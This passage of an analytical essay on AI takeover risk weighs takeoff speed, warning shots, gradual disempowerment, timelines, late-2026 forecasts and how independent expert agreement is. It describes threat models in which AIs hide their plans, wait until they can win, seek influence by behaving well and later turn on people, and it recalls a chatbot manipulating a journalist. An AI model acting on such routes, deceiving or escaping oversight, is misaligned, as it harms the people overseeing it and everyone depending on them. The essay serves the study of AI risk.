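Bostrom's scenario of a single winner depends on a takeoff too short for rivals to catch up. In a longer takeoff, several companies could use AI of similar strength to watch for and resist a system that misbehaves. Harms sees no reason why several AIs couldn't take off at the same time, and the book describes a scenario in which thousands of superhuman AIs wait until they can win.

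This argument assumes that AIs will cooperate, rather than that they will advance suddenly. AIs from different companies might have different goals, and they would have to trust one another enough to act together while hiding their plans from people. Copies of one model could do that more easily, though Collier asks why even Sable's copies would stay united throughout a takeover.

A smooth takeoff could still produce a single winner if it were fast. If progress ran at ten times today's pace, a company three months ahead of its nearest rival would have a lead worth up to two and a half years of progress at the present rate. Whether that lead was decisive would depend on what the company could do with the extra ability.

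Collier doubts that intelligence alone would let an AI defeat humanity. Biologists have told her that an AI would need many rounds of slow laboratory experiments before it could do the kind of bioengineering the book describes. She expects a wide range of ability in which AI outperforms human experts but still can't defeat humanity, and thinks the outcome will depend on how people respond while AI is in that range, on their own or with other AIs. A sudden jump could take AI through that range before anyone responded.

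### Whether there would be a warning

Byrnes expects almost no warning. He predicts in *Foom & Doom 1* that a new kind of AI will gain the power to kill everyone before anyone uses it, even inside the company that built it. If progress were gradual, people would use weaker versions for years, and some of these would do visible harm.

Yudkowsky and Soares think people would waste such warnings. They argue in *Will there be warning shots?* that the damage AI does won't grow in proportion to its progress toward superintelligence, so early incidents will look minor and later ones will seem familiar. A serious disaster would probably involve a fairly weak AI, perhaps one that helped a terrorist make a biological weapon, and companies might respond that the world needed better AI to defend itself. After COVID-19 killed millions, governments did not end the research that makes viruses more dangerous,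 even though experts could not rule out a laboratory leak.

The same page describes a warning that worked, the fire that killed three astronauts during a test of Apollo 1 in 1967. NASA's engineers traced the probable causes, and six of their seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares say NASA could do this because it understood every part of the spacecraft, whereas AI companies can't explain in similar detail why a model misbehaves. Another page on their site, *Won’t there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, discusses the *Titan*, the tourist submersible that imploded near the wreck of the *Titanic* in 2023, and argues that warning signs are useless to people who don't know what to do about them.

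Grace (2021) disagrees that people will stay passive without one unmistakable alarm. She argues that concern usually builds as evidence accumulates, people argue about it, and a few risk embarrassment by speaking up early. She admits that this process isn't clearly good enough for AI. OpenAI's pause this autumn fits both accounts. The company did stop, but cutting off its systems' internet access removes only one way they could do harm and may not change what the systems would try to do.

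Gradual progress could also cross a threshold that nobody had noticed. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a human brain is only three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, yet only humans have reached the Moon. Their figures, which include an unofficial estimate for GPT-4, show OpenAI's models growing about a thousandfold in four years. That is five quadruplings, and none took AI out of human control. The next one might, but a fourfold increase in size is clearly not enough by itself.

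Without a sudden jump, the claim that there will be no warning becomes a claim that people will respond badly to the warnings they get. That may well be right, but it is a prediction about companies and governments, and arguments about the nature of intelligence do little to support it.

### Losing control without a takeover

All the arguments so far involve a moment when AI could seize power. A commenter under Harms's post doubted that such a moment would come, and compared AI to genetically engineered people. If each generation were a little cleverer and healthier than the last, engineered people would gradually fill the most powerful jobs and own more of the world's wealth. There would be no first superhuman for everyone else to watch out for. The commenter found this reassuring because people could correct mistakes along the way, but ordinary people end up without power in this story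 too.

Christiano described two ways this could happen with AI in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. In one, people train AI to improve whatever they can measure. A police force, for example, can measure reported crime more easily than actual crime, and a powerful AI might reduce reports by making people less willing to complain. As AI takes over more decisions, the measures keep improving while the things people care about get worse, and people gradually lose the ability to tell what is happening or change it.

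In his other route, training accidentally produces systems that seek influence. They behave well because doing so gains them influence, and companies put them in charge of more and more. Eventually a shock such as a war causes some of them to fail or turn against people, and the failures spread faster than anyone can contain them. The ending is sudden, but it results from years of growing dependence on AI and doesn't require a sudden jump in AI ability.

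*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, goes further by not assuming that any AI seeks power. It argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to look after human interests, even if every AI does exactly what its owner asks.

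Suppose people earn 60% of national income by working, and AI halves that share every ten years. The share would shrink by only about 7% of its value each year, so no single year would look like a catastrophe, but after thirty years it would be down to 7.5%. Most people would then depend on what they owned or on what the government chose to give them. People who owned AI companies could use their wealth to influence elections and the news, making it harder for everyone else to vote for a larger share.

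Retired people are a counterexample to the simplest version of this argument. Employers don't need them, yet in many democracies they have generous pensions and a great deal of political power. But they paid taxes while they worked, and today's workers expect to retire too. Nobody knows whether voters would keep their influence if employers needed almost none of them. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to worry that voters would lose it, but they don't measure a trend.

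The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this general kind of catastrophe *accumulative*. Her paper *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* contrasts it with a *decisive* catastrophe, such as a superintelligent AI abruptly seizing control. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms, including manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption, interact and weaken society until it can't recover from a shock it would once have survived.

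On this account, the disinformation and unemployment that worried many signatories of the pause letter could be part of an existential risk, even if the signatories didn't think of them that way. But almost any collection of problems might together cause a collapse, and it is hard to say in advance which will. Societies have also recovered from very bad combinations of shocks, including two world wars, so a collapse would be permanent only if something prevented recovery.

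### Whether people could reverse it

Gradual change gives people time to correct problems, and they have done so on a small scale. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, tried to break up a journalist's marriage. Collier notes that such openly hostile behaviour has since become extremely rare, even though hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week. If companies can keep noticing and fixing failures like this, a slow loss of control looks avoidable.

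Competition is one reason they might not. In chess, a person working with a computer could once beat a computer playing alone, but now the person mostly adds mistakes. If the same happens in business, a company that insists on human approval for important decisions will lose customers to one that doesn't. A government could require every company to keep a person in charge, but nobody can easily impose such a rule on rival armies. People may also hand over decisions willingly. One participant in the discussion of Harms's post recalled a developer who objected to a proposed ban on computers making life-or-death decisions. He worked on programs that allocate donated organs, and he was proud that they were fairer than people.

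Depending on AI also makes it more expensive to reverse course. In the same discussion, one person estimated that more than a tenth of the value of America's largest companies depended on AI, and argued that banning further development would cause a market crash. Another asked whether a ban would get easier in five years. Long before AI could resist being switched off, switching it off might cost people their incomes, so the last realistic chance to change course could pass unnoticed.

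Speed matters even without a sudden jump. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect something like a century's worth of technological progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers, even if AI never improves its own software in a runaway loop. At that pace, a law that took five years to pass would be fifty years out of date by today's standards when it passed. If the same changes took fifty years, governments could try several laws and drop the ones that failed.

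Some rationalists' arguments still depend heavily on speed. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replies to critics who think AI will change the world about as gradually as earlier technologies did. The group says its biggest disagreement with them is that it expects AI to enter a self-improvement loop within two to ten years, after which the limits the critics cite will no longer matter. If the loop were weak, the group would have to answer the critics on each limit separately.

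Russell's and Bengio's basic arguments, including the argument for preparing early, lose little without a sudden jump. But without one, it is much harder to defend Yudkowsky's confidence that nothing people learn beforehand will save them, or the older expectation that a single AI will defeat everyone else. This matters for policy, because if superintelligence is certain to kill everyone, the only sensible choice is not to build it, while a lower risk leaves room to argue about safeguards and delays. Collier said she would have agreed with the book if its title had claimed only "an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die".

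## Whether the concern depends on short timelines

People often dismiss warnings about AI because they think human-level AI is a long way off. Whether that is a good reply depends on why the date matters. A short timeline could be evidence that the danger is real, a reason to act now, or just what made someone start paying attention.

### Evidence, urgency and attention

The date when machines will match people is weak evidence of whether they will be dangerous. Moving it from 2060 to 2045, for example, doesn't affect whether a machine with the wrong goals would resist correction. A short timeline does make catastrophe more likely in one way, because it leaves less time to build safeguards. And someone who thinks machines will never match people has no reason to fear that they will take over.

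The AI Impacts surveys allow a rough test of whether concern depends on short timelines. Portfolio lists the year by which researchers saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence as 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. Between 2022 and 2023 the date moved 12 years closer, but the median estimate of the risk of extinction or a similarly severe loss of power stayed at 5%. It doubled to 10% in the next survey, when the date moved only five years closer. If researchers treated nearness as the main sign of danger, the larger change in the date should have had the larger effect. The test is rough because different people answered each survey, and because 5% and 10% are neighbouring round numbers.

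Timelines matter more for deciding when to start preparing. Bengio told the Senate in 2023 that five years was the worrying case because it left too little time. But a person can reject such short timelines and still want to start now. Gary Marcus, one of the best-known critics of language models, writes in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that timelines of two to three years "don't even pass the sniff test". He also wants much more work on AI safety and says that even 10 or 20 years is not a lot of time.

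Hinton and Bengio both spoke out in 2023, soon after shortening their estimates. The shorter estimates may not have caused their concern, because the new language models could have caused both. A system that reasons better than expected is a reason to expect human-level AI sooner and to think that such AI could outwit people. Hinton had also just left Google, so he could speak more freely, and reporters were suddenly asking AI researchers when machines would overtake them. Even a researcher who had worried privately for years might have first spoken out then.

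People whose estimates moved later tell us more about whether concern depends on short timelines. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, but the group kept warning about AI. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) mention that they had just written about how to pace AI development in the United States. At the time, Eli Lifland still did not expect AI to overtake human researchers until around 2030. But the group is small and publicly known for such warnings, so its members may have found it hard to back down.

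### Wiener's warning in 1960

Russell was worried by 2013, although he expected a longer wait than most of his colleagues did. Norbert Wiener was worried half a century earlier and gave no date. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that people could lose control of machines no more intelligent than themselves, because a machine can finish its task long before anyone understands how it is doing it, and criticism may then come too late to help. He compared this with a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react to seeing it.

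Wiener's evidence was modest. The draughts program needed 10 to 20 hours of practice before it could beat its author, and it was clumsy at finishing games it was winning. Chess programs played like fair amateurs. Some of his friends thought a machine would play master chess within 10 to 25 years, but he declined to make a forecast because he was not an expert. (A computer called Belle earned the title of master in 1983, 23 years later.) He expected the brain to remain better than machines at some level of thinking for a long time.

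Wiener also thought that people wanted machines to be both intelligent enough to help them and completely obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience did not go together. He worried about learning machines that might one day control nuclear weapons. Because they could not train on real nuclear wars, they would have to learn from war games, and a machine might win such a game on points while destroying the country it was meant to defend.

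The speed that matters in Wiener's argument is how fast a machine acts, which is separate from how soon it arrives or how fast it improves. On 6 May 2010, for example, automated trading programs, none of them cleverer than a person, helped to wipe close to a trillion dollars off American shares within minutes, before prices largely recovered.

Wiener and Russell show that someone can take the risk of losing control of AI seriously without expecting powerful AI soon. Their examples don't show what Hinton or Bengio would have thought if their estimates had stayed at several decades, since people can reach the same conclusion for different reasons.

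### How much time a warning leaves

An invented example shows how timelines and takeoff speed combine. Let *T* be the number of years until AI gives a warning that nobody can dismiss, *D* the number of years from that warning to loss of control, and *S* the number of years needed to build good enough safeguards. The time to spare is then:

starting now: *T* + *D* − *S*

waiting for the warning: *D* − *S*

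The table gives the result for short and long values of each.

| *T* | *D* | *S* | Starting now | Waiting for the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 10 | 4.5 years late | 9.5 years late |
| 5 | 0.5 | 25 | 19.5 years late | 24.5 years late |
| 5 | 15 | 10 | 10 years to spare | 5 years to spare |
| 5 | 15 | 25 | 5 years late | 10 years late |
| 30 | 0.5 | 10 | 20.5 years to spare | 9.5 years late |
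| 30 | 0.5 | 25 | 5.5 years to spare | 24.5 years late |
| 30 | 15 | 10 | 35 years to spare | 5 years to spare |
| 30 | 15 | 25 | 20 years to spare | 10 years late |

If the timeline is short and takeoff is gradual, people who start now finish too late only if safeguards take a long time to build. They finish ten years early if the safeguards take ten years, and five years late if they take 25. If the warning is thirty years away, people who start now finish in time in every row, even if takeoff lasts six months.

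The last column does not depend on *T*. A society that waits for an unmistakable warning fares the same whether the warning comes in five years or in thirty. Starting now always allows *T* more years of work than waiting, so a long timeline makes early work less urgent but also gives it more time to produce results.

The example assumes that a year of work done now is as useful as a year of work done after the warning. Hanson would dispute this, since he thinks people can do little about a danger before they know what form it will take. Suppose each year of work before the warning is worth only a fifth as much. With *T* at 30, *D* at 0.5 and *S* at 10, the time to spare becomes:

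0.2 × 30 + 0.5 − 10 = −3.5

People who start thirty years ahead would then still be three and a half years late. If Hanson is right about early work, a long timeline is much less comforting, at least when takeoff is sudden.

*S* could also fall once people are frightened. Vaccines usually took about ten years to develop, but companies produced COVID-19 vaccines in less than a year, helped by decades of earlier research. AI might speed up such work further. But Chan and colleagues point out that a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to patients one at a time. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines without making vaccine manufacturing and delivery much faster.

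Nobody knows the value of *D*, but one rationalist has published estimates for something close to it. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* estimates the time between AI that can handle nine in ten knowledge-work jobs and AI that clearly outdoes the greatest human geniuses in nine fields out of ten. It gives a 25% chance that the gap is under one year, 50% that it is under four, and 75% that it is under ten. If the first kind of AI counted as the warning, the second meant loss of control, and safeguards took ten years, people who waited for the warning would be too late about three times out of four.

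The end of *D* may also be hard to see. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the newsletter writer thezvi distinguishes the point when AI is visibly in charge from the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The point of no return could come first, while people still seemed to be running things, as it also could on the gradual routes to catastrophe.

### When self-improvement brings the date forward

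The example treats *T* and *D* as independent, but self-improvement can shorten both. Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could bring the dangers of advanced AI much sooner, leaving less time to agree on slowing down. They argue that governments must make preparations in advance and put them into effect as evidence emerges, because an explosion would outpace ordinary lawmaking.

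Suppose human-level AI is ten years of progress away at the historical pace. If AI speeds up research to a steady 1.7 times that pace, the wait falls to 5.9 years. If the pace starts at 1.7 times the historical pace and doubles every two years, the wait falls to 3.2 years. By then progress is running at about five times the historical pace, so later advances come sooner too.

The figure of 1.7 comes from a real estimate, though the two-year doubling is invented. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the research organisation METR judged how much AI was speeding up the company's work, after examining internal data and interviewing staff over 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises the findings. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on a broad index of ability had risen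 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and METR attributed most of it to AI.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone had raised the pace of AI progress to about 1.7 times its historical level, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August even Kokotajlo, who had the most aggressive forecast among them, gave less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. They all now think an AI able to replace every human researcher at an AI company will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

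Outsiders can't check much of this. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the details could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

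Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model gave a much larger figure than the index, telling METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Yet progress had only about doubled. Either they overestimated their own productivity, or other parts of the work, such as waiting for experiments, offset most of the gain. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck serious enough to prevent further progress.

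Ramez Naam, however, finds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI agents inside OpenAI and Google do far worse on real work than on test tasks. The length of task that OpenAI's agents can complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or METR's test results would imply. Naam had little data from Anthropic, and METR's report covers only Anthropic, so both findings could be right.

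Companies could reach human-level AI soon just by spending more on computers, without AI improving itself, and takeoff might then be slow. But someone who now expects human-level AI sooner because AI is speeding up AI research should usually expect a faster takeoff too.

### Forecasts in late 2026

Forecasters disagree about the date by decades. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares several forecasts and how they define AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, defines it strictly and reports a median date of 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century. The investor Nathan Benaich predicts "AGI 2027" in his *State of AI Report* without defining the term, and Lee asks how anyone could score that prediction a year later. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the typical forecast for the first general AI system was October 2032 as of late July, based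 on about 1,900 people.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What has to happen | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | April–May 2026 | AI outdoes a top-10% expert at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | 2050 |
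| Metaculus | July 2026 | One system does a range of tasks, including passing a long conversation test and assembling a model car | 2032 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | An AI company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI | 2027 |

Different definitions of AGI explain only part of the spread in forecasts. AI Futures Project also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. That standard is at least as demanding as the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, but the typical expert the institute surveyed expected AGI more than twenty years later. The experts answered about six months before METR published its report, and some may have changed their minds since.

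Recent experience favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but were still too slow. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take 6 to 18 months. Todd's own forecasts, in an article arguing that AGI might well arrive by 2030, had also been too slow. But accurate forecasts over 18 months don't guarantee accuracy over ten years, especially if the remaining problems are harder.

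Mathematics gives a recent example of both points. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of experts on whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical questions, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the likelihood at 81%, and another quarter put it at only 30%. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, that he had written with Claude. According to Inc. Russia, a business magazine, the proof passed independent technical checks within a week, but the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, has not yet accepted it. If the proof stands, the sceptical experts were probably too cautious. However, a computer can check every step of a proof, so success in mathematics may be a poor guide to how well AI will do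 at other human work.

The magazine also reports that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%. Among people who take short timelines seriously, thezvi may have reacted most cautiously. He puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and complains that many people waited for METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months.

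### Whose concern should fall if the dates slip

If 2027 and 2028 pass without an AI that can take over AI research, AI Futures Project will have much to revise. It is calling for an immediate pause because it expects such a system in 2027, before companies know how to make it safe. Christiano's warning depends even more on short timelines. According to thezvi, he said in November that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months, so people will be able to judge his warning by the end of 2027. If it proves wrong, Hinton should be less alarmed too, to the extent that his latest alarm came from Christiano.

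Longer timelines would weaken the arguments Hinton and Bengio made in 2023 much less. Copies of an AI can pool what they learn whether they do it in 2028 or 2045. Bengio's question of how to give a machine the right goals would still need an answer, though he would have less reason to fear that governments had run out of time. Russell said in 2019 that superintelligence might be eighty years away, so another decade's delay would change little for him.

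The reason for the delay matters as much as its length. If AI research got harder so quickly that automation barely sped it up, both *T* and *D* would be longer, and almost everyone could worry a little less. If progress instead depended on a single missing idea, as Byrnes believes, *T* would be longer but *D* could still be very short. A pause imposed by governments would reduce the danger only if researchers used the extra years to build safeguards.

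Hastings-Woodhouse argues that AI smarter than people would be dangerous with or without an intelligence explosion, and recommends acting on the assumption that it could come soon. That is sensible for work that would be useful at any date, but riskier for measures that only make sense if such AI is about to arrive. Marcus thinks predictions of imminent AGI have already done harm by making AI companies seem more important than their products justified, which gave them more power. If governments adopt emergency rules for 2027 and such AI doesn't arrive, they may also stop listening to people like Russell, whose warning never depended on that date.

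## What agreement between the two groups shows

Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Yudkowsky all think that people could permanently lose control of AI, and writers who quote them together rarely report more than this shared view. The table below lists what each expected about the timeline, takeoff speed and a jump in ability, with dates because several have changed their minds. "Not stated" means that the person took no clear position at the time. The last column gives what each person's argument for concern has to assume, which can be much less than the person believes.

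| Who and when | Timeline | Takeoff speed | Jump | What the case for concern needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008–2013 | About ten deep insights away (2011) | Anything from seconds to years | Yes | No short timeline, but a fast takeoff and a jump if one project is to beat everyone |
| Bostrom, 2014 | No firm date | Minutes to years likelier than decades | Assumed | The same |
| Christiano, 2018 | No date, but AI transforms the world sooner than in a fast takeoff | Years | Unlikely | None of the three |
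| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | No date | Rapid self-improvement "fairly likely" | Disputed | None, in their view; a jump, in Collier's |
| AI Futures Project, 2025–2026 | 2027, as of November 2026 | Nine months in *AI 2027*, longer in a later forecast | No | A short timeline, for an immediate pause |
| Christiano, November 2026 | High risk of AI takeover within three years | Sustained acceleration about two-thirds likely | Not stated | A short timeline, for the urgency |
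| Hinton, May 2023 | 5–20 years | Not stated | Not stated | None |
| Bengio, August 2023 | 5–20 years | Not stated | Not stated | None |
| Bengio, 2024–2025 | Major risks perhaps 5–10 years away | Sharp acceleration possible | Not stated | None |
| Russell, 2019 | About 80 years | Not stated | Possible | None |
| Russell, 2026 | Depends on unpredictable breakthroughs | Not stated | Not stated | None |
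| Joint statements, 2015–2025 | None, or very loose | None | None | None; signatories' private views mostly unknown |
| Surveyed researchers, 2023 | 2047 | 10% chance of vastly superhuman AI within two years of human level, 60% within thirty | Not asked | Unknown |
| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | Months-long AI research projects automated by mid-2028, tentatively | Possibly ten times today's pace within 18 months | None in their example | A real chance of an explosion, but no jump |
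| Hinton, November 2026 | 3–10 years | Self-improving AI soon; no duration stated | Not stated | None for his 2023 case; a short timeline for the new urgency |

The outside researchers' rows from before 2026 have almost nothing in the columns for speed and jumps. Rationalists therefore can't count Hinton's alarm in May 2023 as support for an intelligence explosion, since his reasons would hold without one. For the same reason, sceptics can't answer him by refuting the explosion. If Thorstad is right that good ideas get harder to find too quickly for an explosion to happen, Yudkowsky loses one of his main premises, but Russell's example of a machine that dries up the river is unaffected.

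Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported a narrower set of claims that the rationalists had also made: AI can surpass people, nobody knows how to give it the right goals, and a capable machine with the wrong goals will resist correction. Anyone who cites their statements from before 2026 as support for more than these claims is adding something they didn't say.

Some outside researchers may have taken self-improving AI seriously but avoided the subject for fear of ridicule, a fear one academic mentioned to Field and colleagues. That explanation fits Hinton and Bengio poorly, though, because in 2023 both were telling reporters that AI might wipe out humanity, a claim at least as likely to draw ridicule. And when Bengio came to think that automated researchers could speed up progress sharply, he published the argument. It is more likely that an intelligence explosion played little part in their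 reasoning in 2023.

### The same estimate for different reasons

Two people can agree on how likely a catastrophe is and still disagree about nearly everything that leads to it. Suppose Ana and Ben both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30% and the chance of an intelligence explosion at 50%. Ana thinks catastrophe is 55% likely if there is an explosion and 5% likely if there isn't. Ben's figures are 35% and 25%. Both reach 30% in the same way, by weighting the two cases:

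Ana: 0.5 × 55% + 0.5 × 5% = 30%

Ben: 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 25% = 30%

Now suppose that new research persuades them both that an explosion is only 10% likely:

Ana: 0.1 × 55% + 0.9 × 5% = 10%

Ben: 0.1 × 35% + 0.9 × 25% = 26%

Ana has lost two thirds of her concern, while Ben has lost very little. If the research had instead raised the chance of an explosion to 90%, Ana would be at 50% and Ben at only 34%. Russell's view is closer to Ben's, and Yudkowsky's view in 2008 was closer to Ana's, though neither gave numbers like these.

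A listener who knows how Ana thinks can also work backwards from her answer. If she says "about 30%", meaning between 25% and 35%, she must put the chance of an explosion between 40% and 60%. If Ben gives the same answer, the listener learns nothing about the explosion, because his estimate would lie between 25% and 35% whether he thought one impossible or certain. The outside researchers' concern before 2026 doesn't confirm an explosion because they resembled Ben, and would have been worried whether or not they expected one.

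Published estimates can mislead in the same way. In December 2024 Hinton put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within thirty years at 10–20%, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). The same article gives Christiano's estimate from September 2026, a 15% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years. Christiano's 15% is exactly the middle of Hinton's range, but his period is a tenth as long. If the yearly risk stayed constant, 15% in three years would become about 80% in thirty:

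1 − 0.85^10 ≈ 80%

If the yearly risk were constant, a 15% chance over thirty years would be only about 1.6% over three. The comparison is rough, because nobody expects the risk to stay constant, and people could lose control of AI without dying out. Hinton also gave his figure nearly two years earlier. Still, someone who read only the two percentages would think the men agreed.

People drop a forecast's conditions as easily as its dates. In his lectures in Toronto that November, Christiano said the chance of an AI takeover would be about 50% if companies built AI as fast as they could. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) adds that he expects the real chance to be much lower, because he doesn't think they will go that fast. He also said he had no mathematical model behind the number.

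Hastings-Woodhouse writes that 53% of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 thought an intelligence explosion at least 50% likely. But that figure includes the 24% who chose "about an even chance", an answer that covered everything from 41% to 60%. Some of them presumably thought an explosion was slightly less likely than not.

### Who wrote the September 2026 paper

In September 2026 Hinton and Bengio took a position on the intelligence explosion itself. This raises the questions of whether the two groups also agree about the explosion and whether the outside researchers reached their view independently.

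The paper by Chan and colleagues has 22 authors. Eight are computer scientists with university posts, including Hinton, Bengio, Andrew Barto and Dawn Song of Berkeley. Song is also Meta's vice president of AI research, as Stan notes. Four other authors have posts at AI companies: OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and the economist Anton Korinek, who divides his time between the University of Virginia and Anthropic.

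Most of the remaining ten work on AI policy or the risks of AI. Alan Chan and Sam Manning are at GovAI, a research centre for AI governance. Tom Davidson is at Forethought, which also published MacAskill and Moorhouse's work. He and Daniel Eth, who is at the AI Policy Institute, wrote Forethought's 2025 analysis of a software explosion. The authors signed in a personal capacity. A Cambridge University programme on AI science and policy published the paper, and GovAI lists the work of Chan and colleagues among its research.

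So this is a joint paper by outside researchers, company scientists and people from effective altruism, rather than one group's confirmation of what another had found. Olson rightly called Hinton's participation noteworthy because Hinton's research laid the foundations of today's AI. But a list of authors doesn't show who worked out the argument and who read a draft and agreed with it.

Seven of the 22 had also written the 2024 *Science* paper on extreme risks: Bengio, Hinton, Song, Jeff Clune, Sheila McIlraith, Philip Torr and Sören Mindermann. Mindermann is the last author on both papers and on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The overlap helps explain how such a varied group came together, but it explains less about what they wrote. In 2024 the same seven went no further than noting that AI was helping programmers. They were already willing to sign together then, so either the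 evidence or the arguments they were hearing had changed by 2026.

When Barto signed the pause letter in 2023, he complained about careless engineering, which has nothing to do with self-improvement. Three years later he signed a warning about an intelligence explosion. We can't tell from his signature what changed his mind, or whether he would give an explosion a 10% chance or a 70% one.

### Where the argument and the numbers came from

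Chan and colleagues trace the idea of an explosion to Good and Turing in their first sentence and cite neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom, but their other references suggest that they also drew on the rationalists. They cite *AI 2027* and a later plan from the AI Futures Project, as well as four works that Davidson co-wrote on AI progress or its dangers. They cite Eth and Davidson for the version of the argument they use, in which software alone drives the explosion. Field and colleagues, who interviewed researchers on the same subject, name Bostrom and Yudkowsky as early theorists of the explosion and report that *AI 2027* has gained traction among AI researchers.

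The numbers come from a small group of people as well. Ho and Whitfill supplied the estimates of *r*. Ho also co-wrote both the study behind the 4.5-month figure for the first doubling and the analysis that Chan and colleagues followed to calculate how many AI researchers OpenAI could run. Whitfill co-wrote the main study of whether computing power would stop an explosion, and is one of the economists whose work they used to judge how close AI is to the threshold. The evidence on tasks that are hard to automate comes from a model by Davidson, Korinek and two others, so two of the paper's authors cited their own work.

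None of this makes the numbers wrong. Scientists routinely use one another's measurements, few people have tried to measure *r*, and Chan and colleagues describe the uncertainty openly. The model's equation is standard in growth economics, a field with no particular connection to the rationalists. But if Ho and Whitfill overestimated *r* because computing power was growing over the same years, all 22 authors relied on the same overestimate, and adding more authors who used it wouldn't correct the error.

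An invented calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose an expert who studies an argument closely accepts it 80% of the time if it is sound and 40% of the time if it isn't. Each acceptance then doubles the odds that the argument is sound. Starting from even odds, three experts who study it separately raise the chance to

8 ÷ 9 ≈ 89%

If two of them simply trust the third, only one acceptance counts, and the chance is

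2 ÷ 3 ≈ 67%

If all 22 had accepted the idea independently, the odds would be more than four million to one. The September paper calls an explosion a possibility, and nobody treats it as evidence that strong. Their agreement is worth more than one expert's opinion but less than 22 independent ones. It is probably worth much less on the value of *r*, which few of them have studied, than on the claim that AI can learn to do research. Hinton, for example, knows as much as anyone about what neural networks can learn, but how quickly good ideas run out is a question for economists and historians of technology.

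### Earlier contacts

Bengio had worked with some of these people before. He and Girish Sastry, another author of the September paper, both contributed to a February 2024 study of how governments could use computing power to regulate AI. Bengio's essay on automated researchers came eight months later. Davidson, Manning and Sastry then helped write the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired. Bengio and these co-authors therefore had plenty of chances to hear each other's arguments, but co-authorship can't show who persuaded whom, or whether they already agreed.

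The link between Hinton and Christiano is easier to document. Hinton co-founded the annual Toronto lectures on AI safety that bear his name, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, and Christiano was the speaker for the 2026 series. Hinton introduced him and has since repeated his warning. Christiano's lectures came at least six weeks after the September paper, so they can't explain why Hinton signed it, but they can explain how his later statements came to sound more urgent.

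There is less evidence for the years before 2023. Bengio said that reading about the dangers of AI had made him more concerned, but that remark is too general to establish that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* or Russell's *Human Compatible* changed his mind. Hinton said he changed his mind because of what GPT-4 could do. Field and colleagues show that Bostrom's work is a recognised part of the subject's history, but not that any particular scientist read it and was convinced.

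### Two ways to read the agreement

The two groups may agree because experts who had long ignored or doubted Good's argument examined it again once AI could do real research, and found it plausible. Or a single argument may have spread through a network of people who know one another, and famous people signed on to it without much new evidence.

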